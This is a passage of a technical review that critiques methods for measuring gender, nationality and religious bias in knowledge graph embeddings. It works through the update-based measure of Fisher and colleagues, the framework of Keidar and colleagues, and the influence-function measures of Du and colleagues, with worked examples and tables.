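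A small example with invented vectors makes this easy to check. Let male be (1, 0), female (−1, 0), banker (0.6, 0.8) and nurse (−0.5, 0.8), with α = 0.01 and (0.1, 0.2) for "has occupation". The difference between the seeds is (2, 0), so each person moves by (0.02, 0). Two very different people give these results:

| Person | Banker: before and after | Change | Nurse: before and after | Change |
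|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.800, 0.812 | +0.012 | 0.360, 0.350 | −0.010 |
| (−0.7, 0.1) | −0.120, −0.108 | +0.012 | 0.540, 0.530 | −0.010 |

The short formula gives the same answers, 0.01 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.012 for banker and 0.01 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.010 for nurse.

Fisher and colleagues came close to noticing this. They remark that the result does not depend on α because the TransE score function is linear. This is true of the ranking, but the scores double if α doubles. The same linearity also makes the result the same for every person. They nevertheless present the average over all humans as a strength, because the result then does not depend on whom the researcher picks.

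A software default could shift the bias scores. According to PyTorch-BigGraph's *From entity embeddings to edge scores*, the library applies the relation to the tail instead of the head by default. The TransE score is then p · (o + r), and every occupation's bias score shifts by the same amount, α(male − female) · r. The ranking of occupations doesn't change, but a score of zero no longer marks a neutral occupation.

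### The same algebra for other models

DistMult and ComplEx multiply where TransE adds, but both are linear in the head vector, so the person drops out again. For DistMult the bias score is

b(o) = α Σ gᵢ rᵢ (maleᵢ − femaleᵢ) oᵢ

and for ComplEx it is

b(o) = α Re(Σ ḡᵢ rᵢ (maleᵢ − femaleᵢ) ōᵢ)

The relations now stay in the formula as weights on each dimension, and they can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose DistMult has the seeds and occupations from the example, with g = (1, 1) and r = (−1, 1). The score for "banker" is 0.01 × 1 × (−1) × 2 × 0.6 = −0.012, so moving a person's vector towards "male" lowers the predicted likelihood that the person is a banker. Projecting "banker" onto the gender direction would still give a male score. For these models, Fisher and colleagues are right that distances between entities can mislead.

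The weights also make it hard to compare the size of scores between models. Based on results from Keidar and colleagues, Kraft and Usbeck advise using the measure only within one type of embedding. One reason may be that a ComplEx score depends on the size of two relation vectors that do not appear in the TransE score.

When TransE uses the squared distance, f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖², the person does affect the score. The gradient of m is 2(male − female), and the change for occupation o works out as

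4α(male − female) · o − 4α(male − female) · (p + r) − 4α²‖male − female‖²

Only the first term contains the occupation. The other two are the same for every occupation, so they raise or lower the whole list together. The two people from the example now give different scores:

| Person | Change for banker | Change for nurse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | +0.0144 | −0.0736 | 0.088 |
| (−0.7, 0.1) | +0.0944 | +0.0064 | 0.088 |

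For the second person, even "nurse" has a positive score and would count as male. But the gap between the two occupations is the same for both people, so both produce the same ranking of occupations. Averaging over everyone in the graph also produces this ranking, which is the same as the ranking by projection.

The average matters only when the score function curves in a more complicated way, as with an unsquared distance. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) applies the measure to people from twelve countries and the Arabian Peninsula. Its version of TransE has such a score function, so the reduction does not cover its TransE results.

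### A projection by another route

For the Wikidata results, then, the update-based measure differs from Bourli and Pitoura's projection only by a constant and the sign. If both methods score an occupation as male on the same vectors, the second result is not independent evidence. Subtracting the gender direction, as Bourli and Pitoura did, would therefore make all these scores exactly zero, even if other traces of gender remained in the vectors.

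The measure is also closer to WEAT than Fisher and colleagues' criticism suggests. With one seed on each side, the WEAT association of an occupation is cos(o, male) − cos(o, female). If all the vectors have length 1, this is (male − female) · o, the bias score without the factor α. Their objection to distances applies to the distance between a person and an occupation, but WEAT would compare the occupation with two seeds. Subtracting one similarity from the other cancels any offset that the relations add to both.

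The remaining difference between the two is vector length, which affects these results. If the seeds and occupations all had length 1, no score could be higher than 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The published score for "banker" is six times that, so the vectors must be longer. A dot product grows with length, so an occupation can score high because it leans strongly towards one seed or because its vector is long. A longer vector might be why "banker" scores higher than "priest", but the published numbers are not enough to check.

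The failed Obama comparison has the same form as well. With dot-product TransE, Barack's score minus Michelle's is (Barack − Michelle) · o. Fisher and colleagues ended up replacing two people with two seeds. That is a real improvement, since the triples of well over a million people shape the vectors for "male" and "female", and only one person's triples shape Michelle Obama's. But the new measure may not escape their objection to averaging. If TransE fits the gender triples well, each man's vector plus g lies close to "male", and each woman's plus g lies close to "female". Male − female is then close to the average man minus the average woman, which is the comparison they had rejected for reflecting who holds which job. (This holds for the distance form of TransE. With the dot product, training pushes the same way but does not force the vectors to match.)

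Researchers on word embeddings have studied a nearly identical score. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a single pair of seeds x and y, the RIPA of a word w is

w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

They prove that for one common type of word embedding, and if the vectors reproduce the statistics of the text perfectly, this is proportional to

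log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

That is the log of the ratio between how often the word occurs near one seed and how often it occurs near the other. If something similar held for TransE, the bias score would follow the ratio of the two groups' rates, which Bourli had rejected in favour of a difference. Nobody seems to have proved this for TransE, and the scores for "priest" and "banker" do not fit it.

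In practice the vectors do not reproduce the text perfectly, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used the difference to test whether the vectors amplify bias. The average gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse" was 0.253 in Wikipedia text and 0.450 in the vectors trained on it. For words picked at random it hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. Fisher and colleagues have no such baseline, so their 0.121 for "banker" could match, exaggerate or understate the association in Wikidata.

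### Two seeds and one difference

Since the people drop out, every score depends on the same two seed vectors. A peculiarity in either one affects every occupation, and averaging does not remove it. In the small example, changing "female" from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2) lowers the score for "banker" from 0.012 to 0.0104 and the score for "nurse" from −0.010 to −0.0116. Fisher and colleagues do not report how much their scores change when they retrain the embedding from different random numbers. The risk of a peculiar vector is probably small for "male" and "female" and larger for "Jewish", whose vector depends on 1,588 people.

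Swapping the seeds turns male − female into female − male, which only flips the sign of every score. The list of the most female occupations is therefore the bottom of the most-male ranking in reverse order, and it contains no new measurement.

The score also cannot show which group is responsible for it. If the seeds are at right angles, with male at (1, 0) and female at (0, 1), occupations at (1.2, 0) and (0, −1.2) both score 0.012. But the first has a high similarity to "male" and none to "female", while the second has no similarity to "male" and a strongly negative one to "female". In the same way, "publisher" could score as Jewish because the embedding links it with Jewish people or because the embedding sets it apart from African Americans, and these two biases would harm different groups.

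Fisher and colleagues note that giving people a fixed label for gender is potentially problematic, but they regard this as a limitation of knowledge graphs that any measure would inherit. They also note that comparing two values at a time is limiting for ethnicity, religion and nationality, because these have many more than two values and a person can have several of them or none. One alternative is to compare a nationality with the average of all the others. Fisher and colleagues chose not to do this because the result would depend heavily on which nationalities went into the average and on how to weight those with few people and noisy vectors. In the dot-product case, this version would still be a projection, with the average of the other seeds in place of "female".

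Even for two seeds, the method has no threshold above which a score counts as bias. Fisher and colleagues rank the occupations and show the top 20, but any direction in the embedding, including a random one, would produce a top 20. The size of the score doesn't help either, because it depends on α. They do not report how many places an occupation moves in a person's predictions when the gender changes, which would help.

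### Occupations gendered by definition

"Nun" has the highest gender score in the Wikidata results, but it isn't a harmful stereotype that nuns are women. The top 20 female occupations also include princess, queen consort, abbess and "woman of letters". Fisher and colleagues separate occupations like these from ones that "we may wish to be neutral", such as nurse, banker and engineer. They decline to draw up a fixed list because they consider the decision difficult and dependent on the user and the application.

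That is a reasonable position, but it leaves the most important judgement outside the measure, namely whether a score reflects social bias or just the definition of the occupation. "Nun" and "nurse" both score high because their vectors point away from "male" and towards "female", and the formula does not distinguish between them. Results for nuns are still useful as a check, since a gender measure that failed to pick them out would be broken, but they are not evidence of social bias. When religion is the sensitive attribute, most of the list has this problem, because occupations such as "Catholic priest" and "imam" are religious by definition.

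It is not always easy to tell whether an occupation is male by definition. Fisher and colleagues suggest that "baritone" may be, although it is the name of a vocal range. Some churches allow women to be priests and others don't, and Wikidata had 270 female priests. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues subtitled *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* "Why Female Presidents are not like Female Popes". A rule excludes women from the papacy, while only history accounts for the lack of a female American president. Counts cannot distinguish these cases, because no woman has held either office. Counts can also be unreliable for occupations that seem clear-cut. Wikidata had eight male nuns and ten male "women of letters", presumably because of errors or labels with a broader meaning in other languages.

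Ethayarajh and colleagues found a partly automatic way to separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. They built one direction from pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". They then removed the gender component only from words more strongly associated with the stereotyped direction. Among strongly gendered analogies, this kept 94.9% of the appropriate ones, like king and queen, and 36.7% of the biased ones. The earlier method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which used a list of gender-specific words grown from a small hand-labelled set, kept 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. A similar filter might remove "nun" and "abbess" from the Wikidata results and keep "nurse". Somebody would still have to choose the stereotyped pairs,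 based on a view of which differences are unfair.

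## Scoring every relation for bias: the framework of Keidar and colleagues

Most researchers who test or debias a knowledge graph embedding decide in advance which social groups to look at. Keidar and colleagues argue that this choice can itself be biased, so researchers may overlook bias in less obvious relations, such as ZIP codes or first names, and give too much attention to other biases.

Keidar and colleagues compute bias scores for many relations and put them in a table, which a practitioner can use to decide what to debias. They call a relation such as gender or nationality "sensitive" if it might be a source of bias, and they use its values, such as "female" or "England", as seeds. Running the same program on several embeddings of one graph might also show whether a bias comes from the graph or from the embedding method.

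The published results cover only the three most common relations in one graph and six common ones in another. Neither set includes religion or ethnicity. Every test concerns professions, so the attribute is still hand-picked.

### Three measures and an average

Two of the three measures need a classifier, a program that learns to predict a person's profession from the person's vector. The predicted profession is ŷ, and the profession in the graph is y. The variable s is 1 for people with a given value of the sensitive relation and 0 for everyone else.

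Demographic parity holds if the classifier predicts each profession equally often for both groups. The demographic parity distance adds up the gaps over all professions a:

DPD(s) = Σₐ |P(ŷ = a | s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | s = 0)|

If the classifier predicts "actor" for 30% of women and 20% of men, and "other" for everyone else, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half the distance, here 10%, is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change to match the other group's distribution. The distance cannot exceed 2.

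The predictive parity distance compares how well the classifier does for each group. Keidar and colleagues print it as

PPD(s) = Σₐ |P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 0)|

The third measure, translational likelihood, is the change in a profession's score after a small step towards a seed, as in the study by Fisher and colleagues. It does not require a classifier.

Nationality and language have many values, so Keidar and colleagues compute a score for each value t₁ to tₙ and take the average:

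bias(s) = (1/n) Σ bias(s = tᵢ)

For translational likelihood, this average would be zero for gender if a step towards "male" is the exact reverse of a step towards "female", because the two scores cancel. The published averages are not zero, so Keidar and colleagues probably dropped the signs somewhere. They also don't explain how they combined the scores for different professions. Their highest TransE gender score for a single profession is 0.037, but the combined score is 1.566, which looks like a total over dozens of professions.

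### Predicting professions from two graphs

Keidar and colleagues used FB15k-237, a reduced version of the Freebase extract FB15k, and Wikidata5m, a much larger extract from Wikidata. They trained TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE vectors on the Freebase data and downloaded pretrained vectors from the same four models for Wikidata5m.

The classifier chose among the five most common professions in FB15k-237 or the ten most common in Wikidata5m, plus "other" for each graph. Keidar and colleagues removed values that appeared fewer than ten times in the test set. According to the main text, the classifier for both graphs was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. According to the appendix, however, the classifier for Wikidata5m was a small neural network.

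On FB15k-237 the classifier was right about half the time. With the six classes weighted equally, its accuracy was 33% to 36%, compared with 17% for guessing. Low accuracy matters because a poor classifier can have a low demographic parity distance. Keidar and colleagues give the example of a graph in which all photographers are Christian. An accurate classifier would score high for bias with respect to Christianity, and a random one would score low.

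The ComplEx vectors may also have a problem. Their reported link prediction accuracy is 18.3% whether the right answer has to rank first, in the top three or in the top ten. This would mean the right answer never ranked second to tenth, which is hard to believe. In the same table, a fifth model's top-three accuracy is lower than its top-one accuracy, which is impossible, so at least some of these numbers are wrong.

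### Opposite rankings from the same vectors

These are the combined scores for FB15k-237:

| Measure | Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| | languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| | nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| Predictive parity distance | gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
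| | languages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| Translational likelihood | gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| | languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| | nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

Gender is the least biased relation and nationality the most biased in every model when bias is measured by demographic parity. Translational likelihood gives exactly the reverse order for TransE and DistMult. Nationality never has the highest translational likelihood, and it has the lowest in three of the four models. Keidar and colleagues recommend looking into nationality because it has "the highest bias scores in all embeddings", which is true of the two classifier measures but not of translational likelihood.

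The measures can disagree because demographic parity compares real men with real women, whose vectors differ in many ways besides gender, while translational likelihood isolates the effect of a step in one direction. The size of the translational likelihood score is not comparable between types of embedding, so a gender score 157 times as large in TransE as in RotatE does not mean that TransE is 157 times as biased.

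Keidar and colleagues suggest that translational likelihood is more sensitive to the embedding method, and that the steadier pattern in the classifier measures may come from the data or the classifier. This seems plausible, but they give no results from repeated training runs. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) found that results for graph neural networks, a different family of models, depended heavily on the underlying architecture and on when training stopped.

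The scores for single professions are uneven too. "Mathematician" is among the five professions most associated with England rather than the United States in all four models, which is some evidence of a stable association. For gender, TransE, DistMult and RotatE all have "model" and "pin-up model" among the five professions most associated with women. ComplEx's top five includes neither, but it includes "Prime Minister of Canada", a post nearly always held by a man. The other three models list the same post among the five professions most associated with Hindi rather than English. Few people have held it, so its vector is learned from few triples and may be mostly noise.

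With ComplEx, even the profession most associated with English has a negative score, −0.0021, so a step towards "English" lowered the score of every profession. A shared shift like this does not change the ranking, but it would still add to a sum of the scores' absolute values.

Demographic parity has a different limitation, because it uses only the classifier's top choice, while link prediction ranks all the candidates. If "chemist" came second for every man and eleventh for every woman, the distance would not reflect that difference. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, argue that demographic parity is unsuitable for ranking tasks such as link prediction. They studied links within and between social groups, but their objection also applies to predicting occupations. A later replication, *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), supports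 measures that take rank into account.

### Goalkeepers are footballers

In Wikidata5m, "position played on team" has the highest demographic parity distance, between 1.11 and 1.26 depending on the model. "Sport" comes next, at 0.64 to 0.78, and the other four relations lie between 0.46 and 0.63. "Position played on team" scores so high because it nearly determines a person's profession. Someone whose position is goalkeeper, for example, is almost certain to be a professional player of some sport. Keidar and colleagues recognise this and say that a practitioner might choose to leave both "position played on team" and "sport" alone.

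*Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, explains that demographic parity may not be meaningful if the data are accurate or if the situation they describe is not unjust. Both conditions hold for goalkeepers, so demographic parity fails in such cases.

Keidar and colleagues also say that the predictive parity distance is low for both sports relations, and they take this as a reason to use several measures. The distance is low for "sport", which scores 0.0 throughout. But "position played on team" scores 0.14 in ComplEx and RotatE and 0.12 in DistMult, and no other relation scores higher in those models.

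The sports test measured how far a player's position predicts a profession and did not involve gender, so Kraft and Usbeck misread the result when they describe it as the most consistent gender bias across the embeddings. Wikidata5m does not include the relation for sex or gender, as Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo noted in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (2023).

### Precision in the text, recall in the formula

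Keidar and colleagues write that predictive parity compares a classifier's precision, for example the share of people it labels as actors who really are actors. But their formula measures recall, the share of real actors whom the classifier labels as actors. Later audits call equal recall "equality of opportunity". Schwertmann and colleagues print both formulas, and the one in Keidar and colleagues' paper matches the formula for recall.

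The formula and the description can give very different results. Suppose 40 men and 10 women in the test set are actors, and the classifier finds 32 of the men and 8 of the women. Recall is 80% for both, so the gap by the formula is 0. If the classifier also wrongly labels 8 other men and 12 other women as actors, precision is 80% for men (32 out of 40) and 40% for women (8 out of 20), so the gap by the description is 0.4.

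You can't tell from the paper alone which quantity is in the tables. The code is public on GitHub (mianzg/kgbiasdetec), and anyone who wants to reuse the scores should check it first.

Either way, the zeros for languages are odd, because they would mean that the classifier did equally well for speakers of every language, in every profession and with all four embeddings. Missing values recorded as zero could produce them. So could a classifier that hardly ever predicts some professions, because it would fail every group equally, with a recall of zero for each and therefore no gap between them.

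### More categories, different scores

Both classifier measures are sums over professions, so the list of professions affects the result. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of men as physicists and 20% as chemists, and the reverse for women. With a single "scientist" class, the demographic parity distance is zero, but with two classes it is 0.2. Splitting a class can raise this distance but never lower it. The maximum predictive parity distance also equals the number of classes, which is 6 for FB15k-237 and 11 for Wikidata5m, so scores from the two graphs are not comparable.

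Averaging over the values of a relation can hide a severe bias that affects only one group. If one nationality has a demographic parity distance of 1.0 and nine others each have 0.1, the average is 0.19, about the same as the gender score in DistMult.

Small groups push the score the other way. Each gap enters as an absolute value, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose nationality has no connection at all with the predictions, and the predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Comparing one nationality with a very large group of other people would still give these distances on average:

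| People with that nationality | Six classes | Eleven classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The published nationality scores for FB15k-237, with six classes, range from 0.277 to 0.361. Real predictions are concentrated in a few classes, so chance adds less to these scores than to those in the table. But nationalities with only about ten people in the test set could have passed the filter, and each counts as much in the average as the largest ones. Gender has two large groups, so chance adds much less to its score. Group size alone may explain some of the difference between the nationality and gender scores.

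*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates this problem in common measures that summarize the gaps between groups. These measures exaggerate disparities because they ignore sampling uncertainty. Slides on the same result in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) warn against comparing such measures across different groupings, as a table that ranks gender against nationality does. The slides also give a correction from the 1950s that subtracts the average variance due to sampling from the variance between groups. Keidar and colleagues do not make this correction, nor do they discuss how their averaging affects what the score means, as Schwertmann and colleagues point out.

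### Scores without a threshold

The framework doesn't specify how high a score must be to count as bias. Keidar and colleagues hope to derive a threshold in later work, possibly from a significance test, and warn that a carelessly chosen threshold could introduce its own biases. A significance test would help to rule out chance, but the relation "position played on team" would pass it easily, and in a large graph many gaps too small to matter would pass too.

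A simpler first step would be to randomly shuffle the nationalities among the people, recompute the score and see how much it drops. The shuffled score would show how much of the original score comes from the number and size of the groups.

Keidar and colleagues answer most of these objections by saying that the scores only inform a practitioner's judgement, and that what to debias depends on the use. For example, information about gender may be unwanted in a system that answers questions about historical figures but valuable in one that helps with medical diagnosis. This defence is fair when the problem is visible, as it is with goalkeepers. It works less well for nationality, because a practitioner who sees scores of 0.280 for nationality and 0.127 for gender cannot tell from the table how much of the difference is due to chance.

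The framework's strongest example is the relation "given name", which few researchers would have thought to test. It has a demographic parity distance of 0.51 to 0.63 in Wikidata5m, and Keidar and colleagues suggest debiasing it, since a first name should not normally affect someone's occupation. But names also indicate gender and nationality, and because Wikidata5m has no gender relation, an association between gender and profession could appear as one between names and profession. Many names are also rare, which inflates the score. A practitioner who debiased the relation would not know which of these effects they had removed.

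## Comparing bias scores with the census: the study of Du and colleagues

Until 2022, researchers who measured bias in knowledge graph embeddings checked their scores, if at all, against counts from the graph itself. In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared their scores with the share of men in each occupation in American census data. They also introduced two new bias measures, one for an occupation and one for a single person, and a way to trace a score back to individual triples.

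Du and colleagues trained 200-dimensional TransE vectors on FB5M, an extract from Freebase, using the squared distance. They call this distance the link prediction error, ψ(h, r, t). A low ψ means that the triple is likely under the embedding. They kept only occupations with at least 400 holders, including both men and women.

### Group bias

The group bias of an occupation is the average error for the women who hold it minus the average error for the men who hold it:

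B_gr(o) = average of ψ(p, r, o) over women − average of ψ(p, r, o) over men

A positive score means that the embedding fits the men better, which Du and colleagues count as a bias towards men.

| Occupation | Group bias | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 0.0865 | 3,110 | 78 |
| Engineer | 0.0626 | 3,761 | 113 |
| Singer | 0.0146 | 17,260 | 13,155 |
| Animator | −0.0170 | 1,342 | 235 |
| Model | −0.0311 | 1,595 | 5,876 |
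| Nurse | −0.0977 | 36 | 466 |

"Animator" has a female-leaning score of −0.017, although men outnumber women by nearly 6 to 1. Du and colleagues conclude that the score depends on more than the gender ratio. They may be right, but they give no margins of error, and a score this small, averaged over 235 women, could be noise.

Everyone in the formula holds the job, and the embedding was trained on their occupation triples. The score therefore measures how well the embedding fits known facts about female and male engineers, not whether it would predict "engineer" for a woman whose occupation is missing. It is also hard to judge whether 0.0626 is large, because Du and colleagues do not report the average error.

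### Individual bias and influence functions

The women and men in an occupation may differ in many ways besides gender, such as nationality or the number of facts recorded about them. Du and colleagues therefore define a second score, for one person p with occupation o. It is the error if p were female minus the error if p were male, with everything else unchanged:

B_in = ψ(p, r, o | female) − ψ(p, r, o | male)

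To get the exact value, a researcher would have to change the person's gender triple and retrain the whole embedding. One training run took about 40 minutes on a single graphics card, so doing this for the 3,874 engineers alone would take about 108 days.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to machine learning. When training has finished, the pulls of all the training examples on the model's numbers balance out. Giving one example a little more or less weight upsets the balance, and the numbers shift until it returns. The estimate takes three steps:

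1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of its pull.
2. Divide by the second derivatives of the total loss (the Hessian), which measure how strongly the other examples resist. This gives the shift in the model's numbers.
3. Multiply the shift by the sensitivity of the bias score to those numbers.

In a small example, a model has one number, θ, trained to minimise the average squared distance to 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best θ is the mean, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we divide the gradient of its loss, 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, by the Hessian, 2, and multiply by 1/4, because it is one of four examples. This gives a shift of −0.75, so the estimated θ is 2.25. The true value is 2, the mean of the other three. With thousands of examples, the gap almost disappears.

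To estimate the effect of flipping a person's gender from female to male, Du and colleagues combine two such estimates, one for removing the triple with "female" and one for adding the triple with "male". The Hessian is usually the difficult part, since it has a row and a column for every number in the model. But the second derivatives of a squared distance are constants, so they could work out the Hessian of TransE by hand. They then kept only its diagonal.

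### The number of links

The individual bias now has a short formula:

B_in ≈ −4 / (α|G|) × (p + r − o) · (male − female)

Here |G| is the number of triples in the graph, and α is the number of triples in which p appears minus the average number for all entities. Du and colleagues show that, for the squared distance, the update-based measure of Fisher and colleagues has the same form without α, apart from a constant. If two people differ only in α, the one with an α of 400 gets a tenth of the individual bias of the one with an α of 40. The reasoning is that when a graph contains many facts about someone, each fact, including gender, matters less. Among journalists, the two measures agreed closely, but many people with a clearly positive update-based score had an individual bias near zero.

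The correction breaks down for a person with the average number of links, because α is then zero, and it has the wrong sign for anyone with fewer. Du and colleagues add a positive constant to α to prevent this, but they don't give its value. The value probably matters little for people with hundreds of links, but it could matter a great deal for people with only a few.

Keeping only the diagonal also changes what the score measures. If someone retrained the embedding with Marie Curie as a man, her husband's vector and the vector for "chemist" would move too, and those changes would affect her own vector. The approximation omits these effects and keeps only a single step from "female" towards "male", which is shorter for well-connected people. Du and colleagues present their measure as an estimate of full retraining, in contrast to the one-step update of Fisher and colleagues, but the formula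 is much closer to the one-step update than this contrast suggests.

This distinction can matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, ranked training examples by their influence on a simple image classifier. The ranking for a one-step update was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking for re-optimising the whole model. The good agreement among journalists may therefore result from the approximation. Du and colleagues did not check any individual score by retraining, although doing so for 100 people would have taken less than three days.

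Retraining would have its own problem, because the effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note this in *Under the Influence*, in a review of the known limits of influence functions. Du and colleagues fixed the random numbers so that every run gave the same result. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a removed triple, but it does not show how much the bias scores would change with other random numbers. Yupei Du had studied the same kind of problem in word embeddings with Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*.

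### Which triples cause the bias

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) had already used influence functions to trace bias to its sources in training text. Du and colleagues did the same for triples, estimating how an occupation's group bias would change if each triple were missing. For "singer", triples that link people with occupations made up 74% of the 1% whose removal would raise the score most, and 78% of the 1% whose removal would lower it most. Removing a triple about a woman usually moved the score towards "male", and removing one about a man moved it towards "female".

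They also found that triples about people with many links had almost no influence, but this result is at least partly due to the approximation, which divides by α.

To test the estimates, they removed between 500 and 5,000 influential triples, in steps of 500, and retrained the embedding each time. For every occupation, the estimated and real changes in group bias had a correlation above 0.95. But each set of removed triples contained the previous one, so both changes kept growing, and two steadily growing quantities nearly always correlate strongly. The sizes of the changes agreed less well. Judging by the axes of the published charts, the estimated change for "actor" reached about −0.04, while the real change was only about −0.006. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, had already found strong correlations alongside large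 errors on other data, and showed that the correlation does not have to be strong in general.

### Debiasing by removing or adding triples

The same removals can serve as a debiasing method. For "mathematician", deleting up to 5,000 triples brought the group bias from about 0.03 to around zero, while deleting random triples hardly changed it. But the user has to choose triples whose removal moves the score toward zero. "Actor" leaned female from the start, and the removals in the accuracy test moved its score further from zero.

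The method also deletes true facts, many of them about people's jobs. If the men who lose their occupation triples still count in the average, the gap narrows because the embedding becomes worse at placing men in the occupation, even if it gets no better at placing women.

The other method adds invented people. If an occupation has more men than women, Du and colleagues create dummy women equal to half the difference, up to a limit of 10,000, and give each of them only a gender and the occupation. (If women are in the majority, the dummies are men.) Engineering would get 1,824 dummy women. These are the published results after retraining:

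| Occupation | Group bias before | Group bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

Du and colleagues do not say whether the new averages include the dummies. If the dummies are included, the 113 real female engineers would be a small minority of the women in the formula. A dummy with only two facts is easy to fit, so the average error for women could fall without any change in the error for the real women.

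The rule also uses the counts, not the scores. Most animators are men, so animation would get about 550 dummy women. But its score already leans female, so the method would probably make that bias worse.

Radstok and colleagues had added real women to the data instead, and the share of women in their predictions exceeded the share in the data. In general, changing the data before training seems promising. Sasaki found that such methods often improve fairness, particularly on knowledge graphs, but that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is also clearer there than on other graphs. Du and colleagues do not report the accuracy of link prediction after either method, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

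### The correlations with the census

For the comparison with outside data, Du and colleagues took the gender distribution of American occupations in 2018 and matched the census categories by hand with occupations in Freebase. They converted the share of men, p, into a log proportion, log(p / (1 − p)), following Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. An even split then becomes 0, and shares of 90% and 10% are equally far from it. (The footnote in Du and colleagues' paper leaves out the logarithm, probably by mistake.)

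The individual and update-based scores belong to people, so they have to be averaged for each occupation. The plain average counts every holder equally. The weighted version adds the average for women to the average for men, so that both genders count equally. These are the correlations with the census:

| Measure | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | not applicable | 0.668 |
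| Individual bias | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| Update-based measure | 0.470 | 0.590 |

Du and colleagues do not state how many occupations they matched, but the published correlations and p-values are consistent with 38 or 39. If there were 38, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.44 to 0.81 for the group bias and 0.33 to 0.77 for the update-based measure, so the table is weak evidence that one measure is better than another. In particular, the difference of 0.02 between the individual and update-based measures gives little support to the correction for links.

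The two new measures also agree poorly with each other. Across occupations, the group bias has a correlation of only 0.27 with the plain average of the individual scores and 0.50 with the weighted average. Du and colleagues suspect that the measures disagree because people have different surroundings in the graph, and that weighting reduces the disagreement by controlling for gender.

There may be a simpler reason. Suppose that, after adding the relation vector, every man in an occupation sits at +1 on the gender direction and every woman at −1. Ignoring corrupted triples, training puts the occupation where the total squared error is smallest, which is the average position of its holders. With three men and one woman, this is 0.5. The men miss by 0.5 and the woman by 1.5, so the group bias is 1.5² − 0.5² = 2. Leaving out the constants and the correction for links, each man has an individual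 score of −0.5 and the woman has 1.5. Other gender ratios work the same way:

| Men to women | Position of the occupation | Group bias | Individual bias, plain average | Individual bias, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

The plain average is always zero, because the errors around an average cancel out. The group bias and the weighted average both rise with the share of men among the holders in the graph. Real embeddings are less regular, as "animator" shows, but this would explain why weighting helps. It also fits Du and colleagues' observation that women's individual scores are mostly positive.

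It also suggests that the scores could largely be an indirect way of counting men and women in Freebase. Correlating the raw counts with the census would test this, but Du and colleagues do not report that correlation. If it were 0.668 or more, the embedding would add nothing to the agreement. For the six occupations in the first table, the logarithm of the ratio of men to women has a correlation of 0.92 with the group bias. Du and colleagues picked those six as examples, so the figure may be too high for occupations in general. Das and colleagues found that rankings by counts and by embedding scores differ considerably, so the result of the test is uncertain.

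The comparison also omits Bourli and Pitoura's projection onto the gender direction. Du and colleagues argue that this projection suits word embeddings better than it suits TransE, but they do not test whether its scores agree less well with the census.

### What the correlation supports

Du and colleagues reasonably take the correlations as evidence that their measures are valid. A score that was mostly noise would not reach 0.67, and the census is independent of both the embedding and the graph. Freebase mainly covers notable people from many countries and periods, while the census covers ordinary workers in one country in one year. This mismatch and errors in matching the occupations probably lower the correlation, so the scores may follow real inequality at work more closely than the correlation of 0.67 indicates.

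The correlation with the census cannot show that the measure has found anything unfair. An embedding that stored the gender ratio of each occupation in the graph, without adding any distortion, would also have scores that correlate with the census, because engineers, for example, are mostly men both in Freebase and in the American workforce.

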